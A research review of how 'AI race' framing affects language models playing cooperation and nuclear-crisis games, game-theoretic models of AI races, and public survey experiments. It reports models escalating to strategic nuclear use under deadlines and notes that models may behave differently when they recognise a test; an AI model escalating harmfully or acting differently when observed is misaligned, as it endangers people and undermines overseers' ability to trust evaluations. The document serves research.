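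Ye and colleagues then kept the paragraph persona and reworded the game. The standard version offered "Cooperate" and "Defect". A moralised version offered a choice between cooperating fairly and exploiting the other person for personal gain, with the same payoffs. This raised cooperation by 19.3 percentage points in GPT-5.2 and by 2.2 in DeepSeek V3.2. The change was not significant in Claude Haiku 4.5 (up 0.8) or Gemini 2.5 Flash (down 9.0). A third version wrongly called cooperating "safer but vulnerable" and defecting "riskier", although a defector always gets at least 1 point and a cooperator can get nothing. This wording had small and inconsistent effects.

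So moral wording clearly increased cooperation in one of the four models, GPT-5.2. A gain of 19.3 points means that GPT-5.2 cooperated at most about 81 per cent of the time with the standard wording, but the same paragraph persona produced 98.2 per cent in the test of layouts. That difference is nearly as large as the gain from moral wording. Either the two tests differed in some other setting or GPT-5.2 varied a good deal between them.

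The loaded verbs are more like the "steal" and "donate" wording used in dictator games with people than like a change to the game's title. None of these tests gave a model the same game under two names, as Liberman and her colleagues did with students.

An older experiment found that wording had little effect. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had seven copies of a model play 15 rounds of a public goods game, in which they could also join a group whose members could spend tokens to reward or punish each other. Llama 3.3 70B contributed 18.7 of its 20 tokens on average, and o1-mini, an early OpenAI reasoning model, contributed 5.4. Rewriting the rules as a narrative left both patterns largely unchanged.

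This null result covers two models, and the test checked whether each kept its broad pattern of sustained cooperation or collapse, so it could have missed a shift of a few tokens. It fits later evidence from Cobben and colleagues, who also found that changing the numbers barely affected Llama 3.3 70B's choices. The 2025 work's main conclusion, that training models to reason makes them free-ride, has held up less well. A few months later, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote out its reasoning before choosing and was the most cooperative model in the prisoner's dilemma.

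### Nuclear crises with a deadline

Payne had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each turn, both sides simultaneously chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. The actions ranged from complete surrender to full nuclear war and were described in words, without numbers to show their severity. Nine of the 21 games were open-ended and twelve had a time limit.

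GPT-5.2 seemed passive in the open-ended games and lost all of them. In games with deadlines, it became willing to use strategic nuclear weapons when time was running out and it faced defeat, and it won 75 per cent of those games. Claude Sonnet 4 won every open-ended game but a third of those with deadlines. No model chose to accommodate the other side or withdraw in any game, though some reduced the level of violence.

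The deadline may well have caused the change in GPT-5.2, but the experiment can't establish this because the scenarios and opponents changed too. Deadlines appeared only in particular scenarios, such as a competition for resources, while other scenarios concerned an ally's trust or the survival of a regime. The published win rates imply that GPT-5.2 played only four open-ended games against other models, three of them against Claude, and eight games with deadlines, five of them against Gemini. Isolating the deadline's effect would require running each scenario with and without a deadline, against the same opponents, many more times.

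A deadline also changes the incentives in a game, not just its wording. It removes the later turns in which a rival could retaliate or reciprocate, and it gives the side that is behind a reason to gamble before time runs out. Payne's result is closer to the attacks on the leader in *Intelligence Rising* than to the effect of relabeling a game. If the result holds up, it suggests that describing AI as a contest with an imminent finish line affects how models play partly because believing in a finish line changes a player's best move.

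The scoring also favoured conflict. Every game ended with a winner (86 per cent by knockout), so two leaders who settled their dispute could not both succeed. This design suits a study of how models reason when they are trying to win, but it is weaker evidence of how often they would seek a settlement if one counted as success.

### Rival teams

Competition between teams can also raise cooperation, at least within each team. Tonini and Galke (2025), in *Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents*, tested three small open models in tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, with neutral names for the two moves. Six players played as individuals in one version and in two teams of three in the other two. In one team version they played only the opposing team, and in the other they played everyone, including teammates.

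| Model | Individuals only | Rival team only | Rivals and team-mates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 22% cooperation | 23% | 32% |
| Phi-4 reasoning | 21% | 13% | 43% |
| Cogito 14B | 50% | 59% | 55% |

Team rivalry combined with repeated play among team-mates raised cooperation in Qwen3 and Phi-4. Rivalry alone raised it only in Cogito, which also did worst on the questions about the game that Tonini and Galke asked after each match. Most of the rise in Qwen3 and Phi-4 came from matches between team-mates, as the instructions would lead one to expect. Players without teams were told to seek the highest personal score, while players in the mixed tournament were told to seek the highest group and personal score. A player who counts the team's points does best to cooperate with every team-mate. A player who always cooperated with team-mates and never with rivals would cooperate in 40 per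 cent of matches, close to Phi-4's 43 per cent.

The only part this doesn't explain is the opening move of each match, when players could not see their opponent's team. Qwen3 and Phi-4 cooperated more on that move too, by 12 and 14 points, though the ranges of uncertainty overlap. The experiment supports the modest claim that talk of an outside rival can increase cooperation between companies on the same side, but it gives no reason to expect more cooperation between the sides.

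### Stand-ins for people, and actors themselves

Very little of this is evidence about people. Ye and colleagues argue that claims based on simulated people should be no stronger than the checks behind them. They call for the lightest checks on work that only suggests hypotheses and the heaviest on policy advice. A 75-point swing from bullet points fails any such check, since no theory of human cooperation predicts that layout would matter so much. When models and people have played the same game, the models behaved more uniformly, and several either ignored a risk or tracked it more precisely than people did. Models have also learned from a great deal of text about the prisoner's dilemma, so one that defects when shown only the payoffs may be giving the textbook answer.

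Language models can still be useful for choosing which experiments to run on people. A team could try fifty descriptions of the AI race on several models in a day, discard those whose effect depends on layout or appears in only one model, and test the remaining few on paid human players.

The risk models pose when they act as decision-makers doesn't depend on whether they resemble anyone. An official who asks a model for advice on a rival's AI programme has to describe the situation somehow, and the experiments suggest that a line about boldness, a request to put the options in a payoff table, or an accident of formatting could change the recommendation. The official would probably not notice, because the model would justify any of its recommendations fluently. Payne describes a 2024 comparison by Lamparth and colleagues in which models facing a crisis between the United States and China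 were more aggressive than national security experts and highly susceptible to how the scenario was framed. Those models are long out of date, but newer ones have shown the same susceptibility.

This matters more when people give models more authority. All the games were simulations with nothing at stake, and a model that recognises a test may behave differently in real use. Cobben and colleagues found signs of such recognition in the models' written reasoning in only 0.34 per cent of cases. That is only partly reassuring, because a model may not write down everything that influences it. Users can fairly easily guard against accidental sensitivity to wording by asking the same question in several forms, and of more than one model, and distrusting an answer that changes.

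Deliberate framing is harder to deal with, because whoever deploys a model chooses its persona. When Cobben and colleagues paired different models instead of copies of the same model, the rate of socially best outcomes fell by 6 points on average, and the most cooperative models bore most of the loss. A company whose negotiating agent keeps losing to more aggressive ones has an obvious reason to add an instruction to win.

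## Is the AI race a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt?

Analysts who advise governments on AI competition often begin by choosing a game to model it, and this framing can change which policies look sensible. A minister who believes the country is in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma has no reason to reassure the rival, who will race anyway, and can only try to win or to change the payoffs. A minister who believes it is in a stag hunt might achieve a lot through inspections and kept promises. The disagreement is older than AI. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) recounts that the political scientist Robert Jervis analysed the security dilemma using both games.

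### Skimping on safety to finish first

The formal argument about AI races goes back to *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a technical report that became a journal article in 2016. In its model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random level of skill and chooses a level of caution from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest skill minus caution wins. The winner's caution is the probability that its AI works safely. If the AI doesn't, there is a disaster and every team gets a payoff of 0.

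A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, and 1 minus its "enmity" if a rival's does. At an enmity of 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Each team weighs a slightly better chance of winning against a slightly greater chance that its victory ends in disaster. If nobody knows anyone's skill, including their own, each team chooses a caution of μ/(*en*), where μ is the highest possible skill, *e* is enmity and *n* is the number of teams. If that exceeds 1, the teams choose complete safety. Caution falls as the number of teams or their enmity rises.

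The formulas give these chances of disaster when skill ranges from 0 to 2, so that the most skilled team's advantage over the least skilled is twice what a team could gain by dropping every precaution:

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any team's skill | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
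| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Surprisingly, knowing more about teams' skills usually increases the danger. A leader who knows that a rival is close behind takes fewer precautions, and a team that knows it is weak gambles. But when enmity is low and skill matters little, it can be safer for teams to know everyone's skill than only their own. When teams know only their own skill and skill matters a great deal, adding teams makes disaster less likely, because the winner is less likely to be a weak team that gambled.

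In this model, political language bears most directly on enmity. Taken literally, Marc Andreessen's claim that Chinese dominance is the greatest risk in AI implies an enmity of at least 1, the model's maximum.

### When racing pays

The RAND Corporation paper *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) is the most direct attempt to determine which game governments are in. It models two countries trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can replace human thinking in most or all economic and military tasks. Each country chooses once, without knowing the other's choice, between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that neglects precautions. Exactly one country builds AGI and receives *A*, while the other receives *B*. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of building it, but if only one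 accelerates, the cautious country's chance falls to *x*. If either accelerates, both lose *c*, which represents the harm from misuse, loss of control or war.

Suppose that coming first is worth 20 points more than coming second, and that both countries lose 5 points if either accelerates. Each has a 50 per cent chance of coming first if both accelerate or both stay cautious, but a country that accelerates alone comes first 80 per cent of the time. Against a cautious rival, accelerating gains a country 6 points from its better odds and loses it 5, for a net gain of 1. Against an accelerating rival, it gains the full 6, because the country loses the 5 points anyway. This is a prisoner's dilemma because each country does better by accelerating whatever its rival does, yet both end up 5 points worse off than if both had stayed cautious.

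With an advantage of 6 and a shared cost of 10, a country that accelerates against a cautious rival loses 4 points, so caution is the best reply to caution. Accelerating is still the best reply to accelerating. Abraham and colleagues call this a coordination game, and it has the structure of a stag hunt. In general, the game is a prisoner's dilemma when the advantage, (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*), is greater than the cost, *c*, and a stag hunt when it is smaller. Dividing the advantage by the cost gives how sure a country must be of its rival's caution before caution is its best choice, a calculation that is not in their report. In this example, it must be 60 per cent sure.

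The model allows both a prisoner's dilemma and a stag hunt, and its designers call it "mathematically neutral", but the paper's title names only the prisoner's dilemma, so an official who reads only the title will miss the other possibility.

How soon countries expect AGI also affects whether restraint lasts. Suppose AGI has a 10 per cent chance of arriving in any year, and each country will accelerate for good once it sees the other do so. A country that breaks the truce has its 6-point advantage for only one year, so the advantage is worth 0.6 points, and it starts a race that leaves it 5 points worse off. Restraint can therefore last even where a single choice would have been a prisoner's dilemma. But if AGI has a 90 per cent chance of arriving within the year, the advantage is worth 5.4 points and restraint collapses. This calculation assumes that progress short of AGI brings the same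 returns at either pace. The RAND version includes those returns, and restraint is easier if careful development brings high returns before AGI arrives. Persuading a government that AGI is a year away therefore makes cooperation harder, even if its view of the prize and the danger stays the same.

Two of the model's assumptions matter a good deal. First, the full shared danger arises as soon as one country accelerates, so holding back alone never makes anyone safer. If two reckless programmes were much more dangerous than one, a country could do better by holding back even when the other accelerated, and the game could become Chicken. Second, the model includes only the danger added by going faster than a baseline pace. It also assumes that somebody will build AGI, so someone who thinks AGI will be equally dangerous at any pace has no reason in the model to slow down.

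### When self-interest favours a pause

Critics of a moratorium on superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly outperforms people in virtually every economically relevant field, say each state would have reason to break it. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) uses a model to show that this depends on how bad losing control would be. In the model, two states each choose to race or pause. Racing improves a state's chance of winning, but a state that wins by racing has a 15 per cent chance of losing control of the system, a catastrophe for both. A state that wins while pausing runs no such risk. A safe victory is worth 1. A safe defeat is worth 0 if the winner takes everything, and more if some of the benefits spread.

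In Roussel and colleagues' model of a winner-takes-all race between two equally capable states, each state's strategy depends on the ratio of the harm from losing control to the value of a safe victory. At the lower of the two levels of technological uncertainty that the paper illustrates, its formulas put the cut-offs at about 1.6 and 8.9. Below 1.6, each state races whatever the other does, which the paper calls Preemption. Between 1.6 and 8.9, each state pauses if the other pauses and races if the other races. The paper calls this Trust, and it is a stag hunt. Above 8.9, each state pauses whatever the other does, which the paper calls Safe Harmony.

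A fourth world, Subversion, arises only when one state is stronger than the other. If the stronger state would win nine times in ten when both behave alike, it prefers to pause once the cost passes about 1, whatever its rival does. The weaker state prefers to race until the cost reaches about 3.7, because cutting corners is its only real chance of winning. Between those values, assurances from the stronger state don't help, because the weaker one isn't racing out of fear.

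A moratorium is in both states' interest when they think losing control would be bad enough compared with what the winner gains. It becomes easier as the winner's advantage shrinks. If a safe defeat is worth 0.3 instead of 0, the cut-offs for equal states fall to about 0.8 and 5.9. Greater uncertainty about the technology also lowers them, so confident announcements about superintelligence can push states towards Preemption.

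The model's assumptions favour a moratorium more than they appear to. If two states pause, one of them still wins safely, and neither loses anything from the delay. This describes slow and careful development better than a ban, under which nobody would win the prize. The 15 per cent figure also comes from surveys of how dangerous researchers think advanced AI is overall, whereas the model should use only the danger that racing adds. Two of the paper's co-authors work for the Future of Life Institute, which published a call to prohibit superintelligence in 2025.

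Roussel and colleagues think governments are moving towards the conditions for a pause, because the perceived harm from losing control is rising. They cite the open letters of 2023, American opinion polls and the declaration that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park. This is decent evidence about researchers and the American public, but weaker evidence about the two governments that would have to agree.

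### The stag and the realists

Babic and Wong (2026) argue for the stag hunt view in *Countries must move beyond seeing AI as a race*, without a formal model. They say that people race for something only one of them can have, but one country's use of an AI model doesn't use it up, and anyone can run the models that the Chinese company DeepSeek releases. Their "stag" is partly avoiding shared mistakes, such as exaggerating the threat from the other side or deploying AI recklessly in a conflict, and partly the gains from commercial development.

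The fact that software can be copied does not by itself make the AI race a stag hunt. Countries that share a chatbot still cannot both have a military lead over each other. Whether the race is a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma depends on whether a country does better by racing when its rival holds back, and copying affects this only by making a lead shorter. A stag hunt is also less comforting than the essay implies, since mutual racing is stable in it too.

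In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) reach a similar conclusion more carefully. They start with the prisoner's dilemma that supporters of racing have in mind, in which a lone racer gets 4, two cautious countries get 3 each, two racers get 2 each and a country that holds back alone gets 0. They lower the payoff for two racers to 1 because of the risk of catastrophe, and the lone racer's payoff to 3 because it may not gain a decisive strategic advantage, a technological lead large enough for lasting dominance. They conclude that racing no longer dominates.

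With those numbers, though, racing scores the same as holding back against a cautious rival and 1 point more against a racing one, so a country with any doubt that its rival will hold back should race. Their argument therefore depends on its later steps, in which cooperation brings benefits of its own and deterrence makes the rival less likely to race. They decline to say what a country should do if it is certain that its rival will race.

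One game may not be enough to describe the whole competition. In their scenarios, Cobben and colleagues treat races for capability as prisoner's dilemmas and the adoption of safe practices as stag hunts. A government could accept both descriptions and share safety research with a rival while competing on everything else.

Realists, who hold that states must look after their own security because nobody can enforce promises between them, have a serious reply that starts from what the winner would gain. In 2024 the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage, and that a country with a healthy lead could use part of it to make AI safe. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, answer that this plan assumes China would not attack first and Washington would actually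 use its lead for safety. In a separate paper, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that a lead would last, since AI companies cannot yet stop a determined state from stealing their models. Dung is an author of both papers and of the moratorium model, so these are not three independent opinions.

Neither side can be sure what its rival intends, either. Sceptics of a moratorium at the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, pointed out that the head of the Chinese company Alibaba had announced a roadmap to superintelligence with more than 53 billion dollars of investment. Rendall and colleagues reply that China does not appear to be racing to superintelligence, and that neither side has imposed the secrecy that marked the nuclear arms race. They concede that this describes only China's public behaviour, and a realist would press that point.

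The strongest realist point is that AI is harder to verify than missiles. Rendall and colleagues accept that inspectors cannot count AI as they count missiles, and that tests of its abilities are often wrong. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, show how much verification matters. In their model, two firms choose how fast to develop AI while safety improves at a steady, slower rate. Once the leading firm's AI gets ahead of safety, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits for good. If that risk is low, racing suits both firms. If it is high, they can keep pace with safety, and unrestrained racing is no longer an equilibrium. If it is moderate, both would do better at the safe pace, but racing and restraint are each stable, as in a stag hunt.

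This holds while each firm can see the other's progress. If progress stays hidden until a product's release, a firm can build a lead before its rival reacts. In the middle range, with a limit on how high the risk can go, a long enough delay makes restraint impossible to sustain, although both firms would still prefer it. Secrecy has then put them in a prisoner's dilemma. *Racing to Ruin* (2026), an earlier paper by the same two economists, examines firms that would stop if and only if their rivals stopped. When these firms cannot monitor each other well, they enter a war of attrition, each holding out in the hope that the other will quit first.

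This seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues, who found that knowledge makes a race more dangerous. But their teams choose only once, so they can use the knowledge only to judge how closely a rival is following. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can respond to what they see, and the prospect of a response deters them from defecting. Openness helps while rivals can still change course, but it may hurt when they are about to finish.

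### Three beliefs

The RAND payoffs can show how much each belief matters. Suppose losing control would lower each side's payoff by 100 points, so a 10 per cent chance of it lowers the expected payoff by 10. As before, a country that accelerates alone comes first 80 per cent of the time. The table shows how sure a country must be that its rival will hold back before holding back is the better choice. These numbers are illustrative and do not come from the RAND report.

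| Value of being first instead of second | 5% chance that racing leads to loss of control | 10% chance | 20% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 60% | 30% | 15% |
| 20 points | None: racing dominates | 60% | 30% |
| 50 points | None: racing dominates | None: racing dominates | 75% |

Only the ratio of prize to danger matters, so doubling the prize has the same effect as halving the danger. A country that is 50 per cent sure its rival will hold back does the same in three of the nine cases, and one that is 70 per cent sure does so in five. In another three cases, a country does not hold back even if it is certain that its rival will.

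Rhetoric can most easily change beliefs about the size of the prize, because nobody has seen it. Suppose the danger is 10 per cent and a speech convinces a government that being first is worth 50 points, not 20. A government that would have held back with 60 per cent confidence in its rival will now race regardless. "Better dead than Red", the Cold War slogan that Rendall and colleagues quote from a paper on AI strategy, goes further and implies that defeat would be worse than the catastrophe. Speeches don't change the actual size of the prize, which depends on how fast rivals can copy or steal an advance and how quickly a lead in software becomes a lead in weapons.

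Warnings can also change officials' beliefs about the danger, though accidents and research probably change them more. Persuading one government is not enough to prevent a race. Suppose the prize is 20 points, and one side puts the danger at 20 per cent and the other at 5. The second will race whatever the first does, and the first, if it knows this, will race as well. The RAND model assumes that both countries see the same risks, a limitation its designers acknowledge.

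A country's words also affect the chance that its rival holds back, because the rival is listening, and they probably lower that chance more easily than they raise it. In the RAND payoffs, a country that plans to race still gains if its rival holds back, so it has reason to promise restraint, and the rival should discount the promise. Announcing that it will win at any cost is easier to believe, because the announcement makes its rival more likely to race, which hurts the country that made it. The rival might still suspect that a politician was only playing to a domestic audience.

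Framing does not change how much speed a developer gains by dropping precautions, which determines the value of racing alone. Nor does it change how long a secret training run stays secret, which determines how long a cheater keeps its advantage. Better safety engineering could reduce the speed gain, and inspection could expose secret runs sooner. A government that expected neither could accept the stag hunt argument and still race.

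## Survey experiments on race, war and cooperation

Talk of an AI race affects policy only if it changes somebody's mind, and voters are the easiest people to test. In a survey experiment, researchers show randomly chosen groups different versions of a text and compare their answers, so any difference too large to be due to chance must come from the wording.

Zhang and Dafoe (2019) ran the most direct early test in *Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends*, a survey of 2,000 American adults. Their chapter *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* describes the design. Everyone first read that, according to leading analysts, the United States and China were beginning an "AI arms race" and spending billions of dollars on AI for weapons, surveillance and propaganda. A quarter read nothing more, and the rest read one of three continuations.

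The nationalist text argued that the government should invest much more to stay ahead, and quoted a senior official's leaked memo, which said China was on a path to "getting there first". The war-risks text warned that both countries might deploy military systems they could not control, and quoted Elon Musk's opinion that competition for AI superiority was the most likely cause of a third world war. The common-humanity text repeated that warning but ended with Stephen Hawking, who feared that AI could be the worst event in the history of civilisation but thought it could benefit the whole world if properly managed.

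Respondents then rated two statements. One said that the United States should invest more in military AI so as not to fall behind China, even if that made the arms race worse. The other said that it should work hard to cooperate with China to avoid the dangers of an arms race, even at the cost of some American advantages. *Appendix B* of the survey report gives the answers, which come to these totals:

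| Text added to the arms-race opening | Invest: agree | Invest: disagree | Cooperate: agree | Cooperate: disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.4% | 13.8% | 48.5% | 15.7% |
| Nationalist | 47.8% | 17.0% | 45.9% | 18.5% |
| War risks | 46.1% | 19.8% | 50.3% | 15.7% |
| Common humanity | 49.7% | 12.9% | 51.2% | 15.2% |

About half of each group agreed with each statement, whatever they had read. The one significant effect Zhang and Dafoe report is that the war-risks text cut agreement with military investment by 27 per cent. The share agreeing fell by only about 3 percentage points, while the share disagreeing rose by 6. The 27 per cent is probably a proportional change in the average score on the survey's scale, which runs from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). Among people with an opinion, the average was about 0.62 with no added text and 0.43 after the war-risks text, a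 fall of roughly 30 per cent.

Even this one effect is uncertain. Three texts and two statements make six comparisons, so there is roughly a one in four chance of at least one being significant at the 5 per cent level even if none of the texts had any effect. The common-humanity group read the same warning about accidents, yet supported military investment as much as the people who read nothing extra. Musk's line about a world war may have caused the drop, or Hawking's more hopeful ending may have cancelled out the warning's effect, but chance is also a plausible explanation.

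The nationalist text, which comes closest to what politicians now say about AI, had no detectable effect. This doesn't show that talk of a race is harmless, because all four groups read the opening about an arms race, and both statements mentioned an arms race again. If the phrase itself hardened people's attitudes, it did so in every group, and a comparison between the groups could not detect it.

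Its more interesting result may be that people did not treat the two policies as opposites. The correlation between the two answers was −0.05, where −1 would mean that everyone who favoured one policy opposed the other. In the breakdown by group in *Appendix C*, the correlation was strongest, at −0.12, among people who had read about the risks of war, and even there knowing one answer barely helps to predict the other. According to the chapter, 29 per cent of those who favoured cooperation also favoured investment. With so weak a correlation one would expect about half, so the figure may refer to the whole sample. Some people agree with nearly any statement in a survey, which could hide a real tension between the two answers, but a strong tension would probably still have shown.

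A player in the prisoner's dilemma or the stag hunt has to pick one move, but many Americans evidently thought their country could arm and negotiate at once, as it did with the Soviet Union. They were not confident that negotiating would work. When Zhang and Dafoe asked how likely the United States and China were to cooperate, the average guess was 48 per cent for making AI safe and aligned with human values, and 40 per cent for stopping AI surveillance that violates privacy.

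### A race against a problem

"Arms race" combines the metaphors of war and a race, which psychologists have compared in messages about climate change. Flusberg, Matlock and Thibodeau (2017), in *Metaphors for the War (or Race) Against Climate Change*, had Americans read a short article about cutting the country's carbon emissions. One version described the effort as a war, another described it as a race, and a third referred only to the issue of climate change. The article's goals lay in either the near or the distant future.

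The Conversation's *Communicating climate change* describes an online experiment in which 3,000 people read slightly different versions of a text. The country would "combat" excessive energy use in the war version and "go after" it in the race version. Readers of the war version saw more urgency and risk than those of the race version, and were more willing to change their own habits, whether the deadline was near or far. People who read the plain version mostly fell in between. The researchers suggest that war brings to mind death, destruction and the consequences of defeat. Lancaster University's *The climate battle in America* describes a later study in which war metaphors raised readers' fear and anxiety.

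This counts against critics' view that "race" is an inflammatory word. If anything, calling climate policy a race made people feel less urgency than using no metaphor. But the opponent in that article was a problem that threatened everyone, so no group of people would lose to another, whereas "the AI race with China" implies that a country will lose. People may be alarmed more by the named rival and the thought of losing to it than by the word "race", which would also explain why the word can describe a charity run.

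### Seeing it from the other side

The security dilemma depends on countries misreading their rivals' actions. In *Perspective Taking and the Security Dilemma*, Kertzer, Brutger and Quek (2024) looked for this misreading in parallel experiments on the public in China and the United States. They found patterns of thought consistent with the dilemma in both countries, especially among the Chinese respondents.

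The three political scientists found that asking people to see the situation as the other side does changed the policies they preferred, but that it could "often lead to escalation rather than cooperation". It was liable to backfire when people felt that the other side threatened their identity or goals. This makes sense in terms of the stag hunt. Someone who imagines the view from Beijing may conclude that China's leaders are frightened and will therefore build as fast as they can. That may be a more accurate picture of the rival, but it lowers the estimated chance that the rival will cooperate.

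Other reassurances have done little better. Bell and Quek's *How Intractable is the Security Dilemma?* (2025) surveyed both publics in early 2020 and again in mid-2023. It prompted people to consider four things that scholars expect to calm the dilemma: the difference between offensive and defensive weapons, trade ties, nuclear deterrence, and the fact that the other side faces the same problem. None of the prompts eased people's sense of threat much. But a sentence in a questionnaire is a weak version of any of these, so the result is stronger evidence against reassuring words than against actual arrangements such as inspections.

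*The Damocles Delusion* reports experiments in the United States and China in which a sense of state power made people see more threat, apparently because they relied more on gut feeling. It also draws support from a survey of Russian elites and from the language of American officials during the Cold War. A leader who tries to calm the public by saying that their country dominates AI might therefore make them more suspicious of the country in second place.

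In two experiments on the US-China trade war, reported in *Relative Gains in the Shadow of a Trade War*, Yeung and Quek (2022) found that people wanted their country to gain more than its partner when both were gaining, but that this preference faded when the partner was losing. Participants cared somewhat about relative gain but did not want to ruin the other side. This is closer to the mild competitiveness that makes a stag hunt harder than to the kind that makes cooperation impossible.

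*Win-Win Deescalation* (2024), by Koo and Quek, concerns how a government can back down without looking beaten. Some ways of describing a retreat as a win reduced the political damage to the Chinese government at home. But when the American side used the same descriptions, they could make it harder for Beijing to back down, even if Washington was the one that had retreated. This is evidence that a claim of victory aimed at the public at home also affects the public abroad, a problem that a laboratory game between two strangers leaves out. An AI agreement that each president presents as a win would have the same problem.

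### Leading, and what it costs

Several recent polls asked about American leadership in AI in different ways, and their answers allow a rough comparison. Opinion polls are not experiments, though, since everyone in a poll usually answers the same question.

In spring 2025, RAND asked 2,000 Americans how important it was for the United States to be the world leader in developing and using AI, from 0 (unimportant) to 10 (critical to the national interest). Seventy-two per cent answered 6 or above, and 37 per cent answered 10. The figures were almost identical, 72 and 38 per cent, when RAND asked how concerned people would be if China became the leader. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) takes this as a "resounding yes" to the idea that AI is a contest the country must win. However, the question did not mention winning. Most people will say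 that it is important for their country to lead in most things, and respondents did not have to give anything up to answer 10.

Support for leading in AI looks weaker when the answer choices are worded differently. In Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), a survey of 3,488 adults that June, 43 per cent said it was extremely or very important for the United States to be the world's leader in developing AI. Another 34 per cent said it was somewhat important, and 22 per cent said not too important or not at all. A reporter could truthfully write either that 77 per cent of Americans think leading is at least somewhat important or that most do not think it very important. The top two answers were more common among Republicans than Democrats (54 per cent against 34) and among people over 65 than those under 30 (56 against 26).

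In April 2026 the polling firm Change Research asked 2,702 registered voters to choose between stricter rules for AI and keeping the lead over China. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports that a majority chose the rules, but does not give the percentage. Even with that trade-off, more Republicans wanted regulation than opposed it. In a March 2025 survey, the firm had also found majorities both for stricter rules that would make American companies less competitive and for keeping America's lead and slowing China down. Like the people Zhang and Dafoe surveyed, these voters wanted both, and the firm learned which they wanted more only by making them choose.

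An earlier poll shows how much the setup of that choice matters. In June 2024 the AI Policy Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for caution in AI development, asked 1,040 Americans to choose between "moving forward on AI as fast as possible to be the first country" with extremely powerful AI and a "careful controlled approach" that would keep dangerous tools from terrorists and foreign adversaries. TIME reported that 75 per cent of both Democrats and Republicans preferred the careful approach. But only that option offered protection from adversaries, so respondents worried about China had good reason to choose it. When asked how the country should use its lead, 50 per cent wanted to stop any country from building a powerful system, by enforcing safety restrictions and testing. Only 23 per cent wanted to build as fast as possible and gain a decisive advantage over Beijing.

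The Change Research question is the harder test because it states the loss to China explicitly. Even so, its respondents may have thought they were giving up very little. In Pew's survey, only 12 per cent of Americans thought the United States was ahead of China in AI, while 36 per cent thought China was ahead, 18 per cent thought the two were level and 33 per cent were not sure. Zhang and Dafoe found a smaller gap years earlier, when 53 per cent of Americans rated China's AI research above average or best in the world and 46 per cent said the same of their own country's. A warning that strict rules would hand the lead to China should have little effect on someone who thinks China already has it. People might be less willing to put safety first if a poll told them beforehand that the United States was ahead, or if it described the loss as permanent Chinese dominance.

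Jones (2026), in *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds*, describes a poll in which limits on AI were more popular than the view that it is important for America to lead China in technology. A coalition of musicians, actors and writers, many of whom have jobs threatened by AI, commissioned the poll. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes an experiment on how the features of a proposed AI regulation affect people's support for it. Its three main hypotheses compare safety with innovation, governments with private firms, and international with national rules, and none concerns whether the proposal calls AI a race.

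Evidence from China is scarcer. In April 2024, Corvino and Li (2024), in *Survey*, asked 1,028 students at Tsinghua and Peking universities whether they agreed that AI "will be developed safely without cooperation between China and the United States". Nearly 61 per cent disagreed and 26 per cent agreed, so most thought cooperation necessary. The students are an elite group, and their answer matches their government's official line. They also had to submit their WeChat IDs to be paid, which may have made them guarded, as Corvino and Li acknowledge. The question also didn't measure whether students expected cooperation, which is the belief that matters in a stag hunt.

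### The experiment nobody has run

No published experiment from 2024 to 2026 appears to have tested the effect of the phrase "AI race" by describing AI development as a race to one group and giving another group the same facts without the word. This is surprising, since official documents now use the phrase routinely and the test would cost no more than an ordinary poll. RAND and Pew also present their poll results as views of a global "race", although the questions they report ask about leadership.

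There also does not seem to be a test on officials, which would be more useful still. The nearest thing is a study of how officials talk about China. For *Under Pressure*, Cerny and Truex (2024) interviewed more than 50 people in Washington's foreign policy community and surveyed nearly 500. They found that opinions varied more than the community's reputation suggests. But many participants complained of "hawkflation", a drift towards tougher positions, and about a quarter of those surveyed reported professional pressure.

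Experiments on the public may be a fair guide to how officials would respond. In *Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior* (2022), Kertzer compared political elites with ordinary people across 162 pairs of experimental results and concluded that political scientists exaggerate the difference. *Hawkish Biases and Group Decision-Making* (2022), by Kertzer, Holmes and colleagues, found that groups were as prone as individuals to several errors of judgement that favour conflict, so working in a group does not seem to protect officials from such errors. *Diplomacy by Committee* (2025), by Wayne, Mukaigawara and colleagues, found that groups started with a higher estimate of an adversary's resolve than individuals did and revised it less in response to new information. If that holds in government, the first briefing a committee hears about a rival's AI programme could matter more than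 later ones.

The effects may also be smaller among officials than in surveys. *Abstraction and Detail in Experimental Design* (Brutger, Kertzer and colleagues, 2023) found that adding context to a scenario weakens the effect of whatever the experimenters vary. An official who reads about AI every day has far more context than someone who has just read a paragraph in an online survey, so changing a single word should affect the official less.

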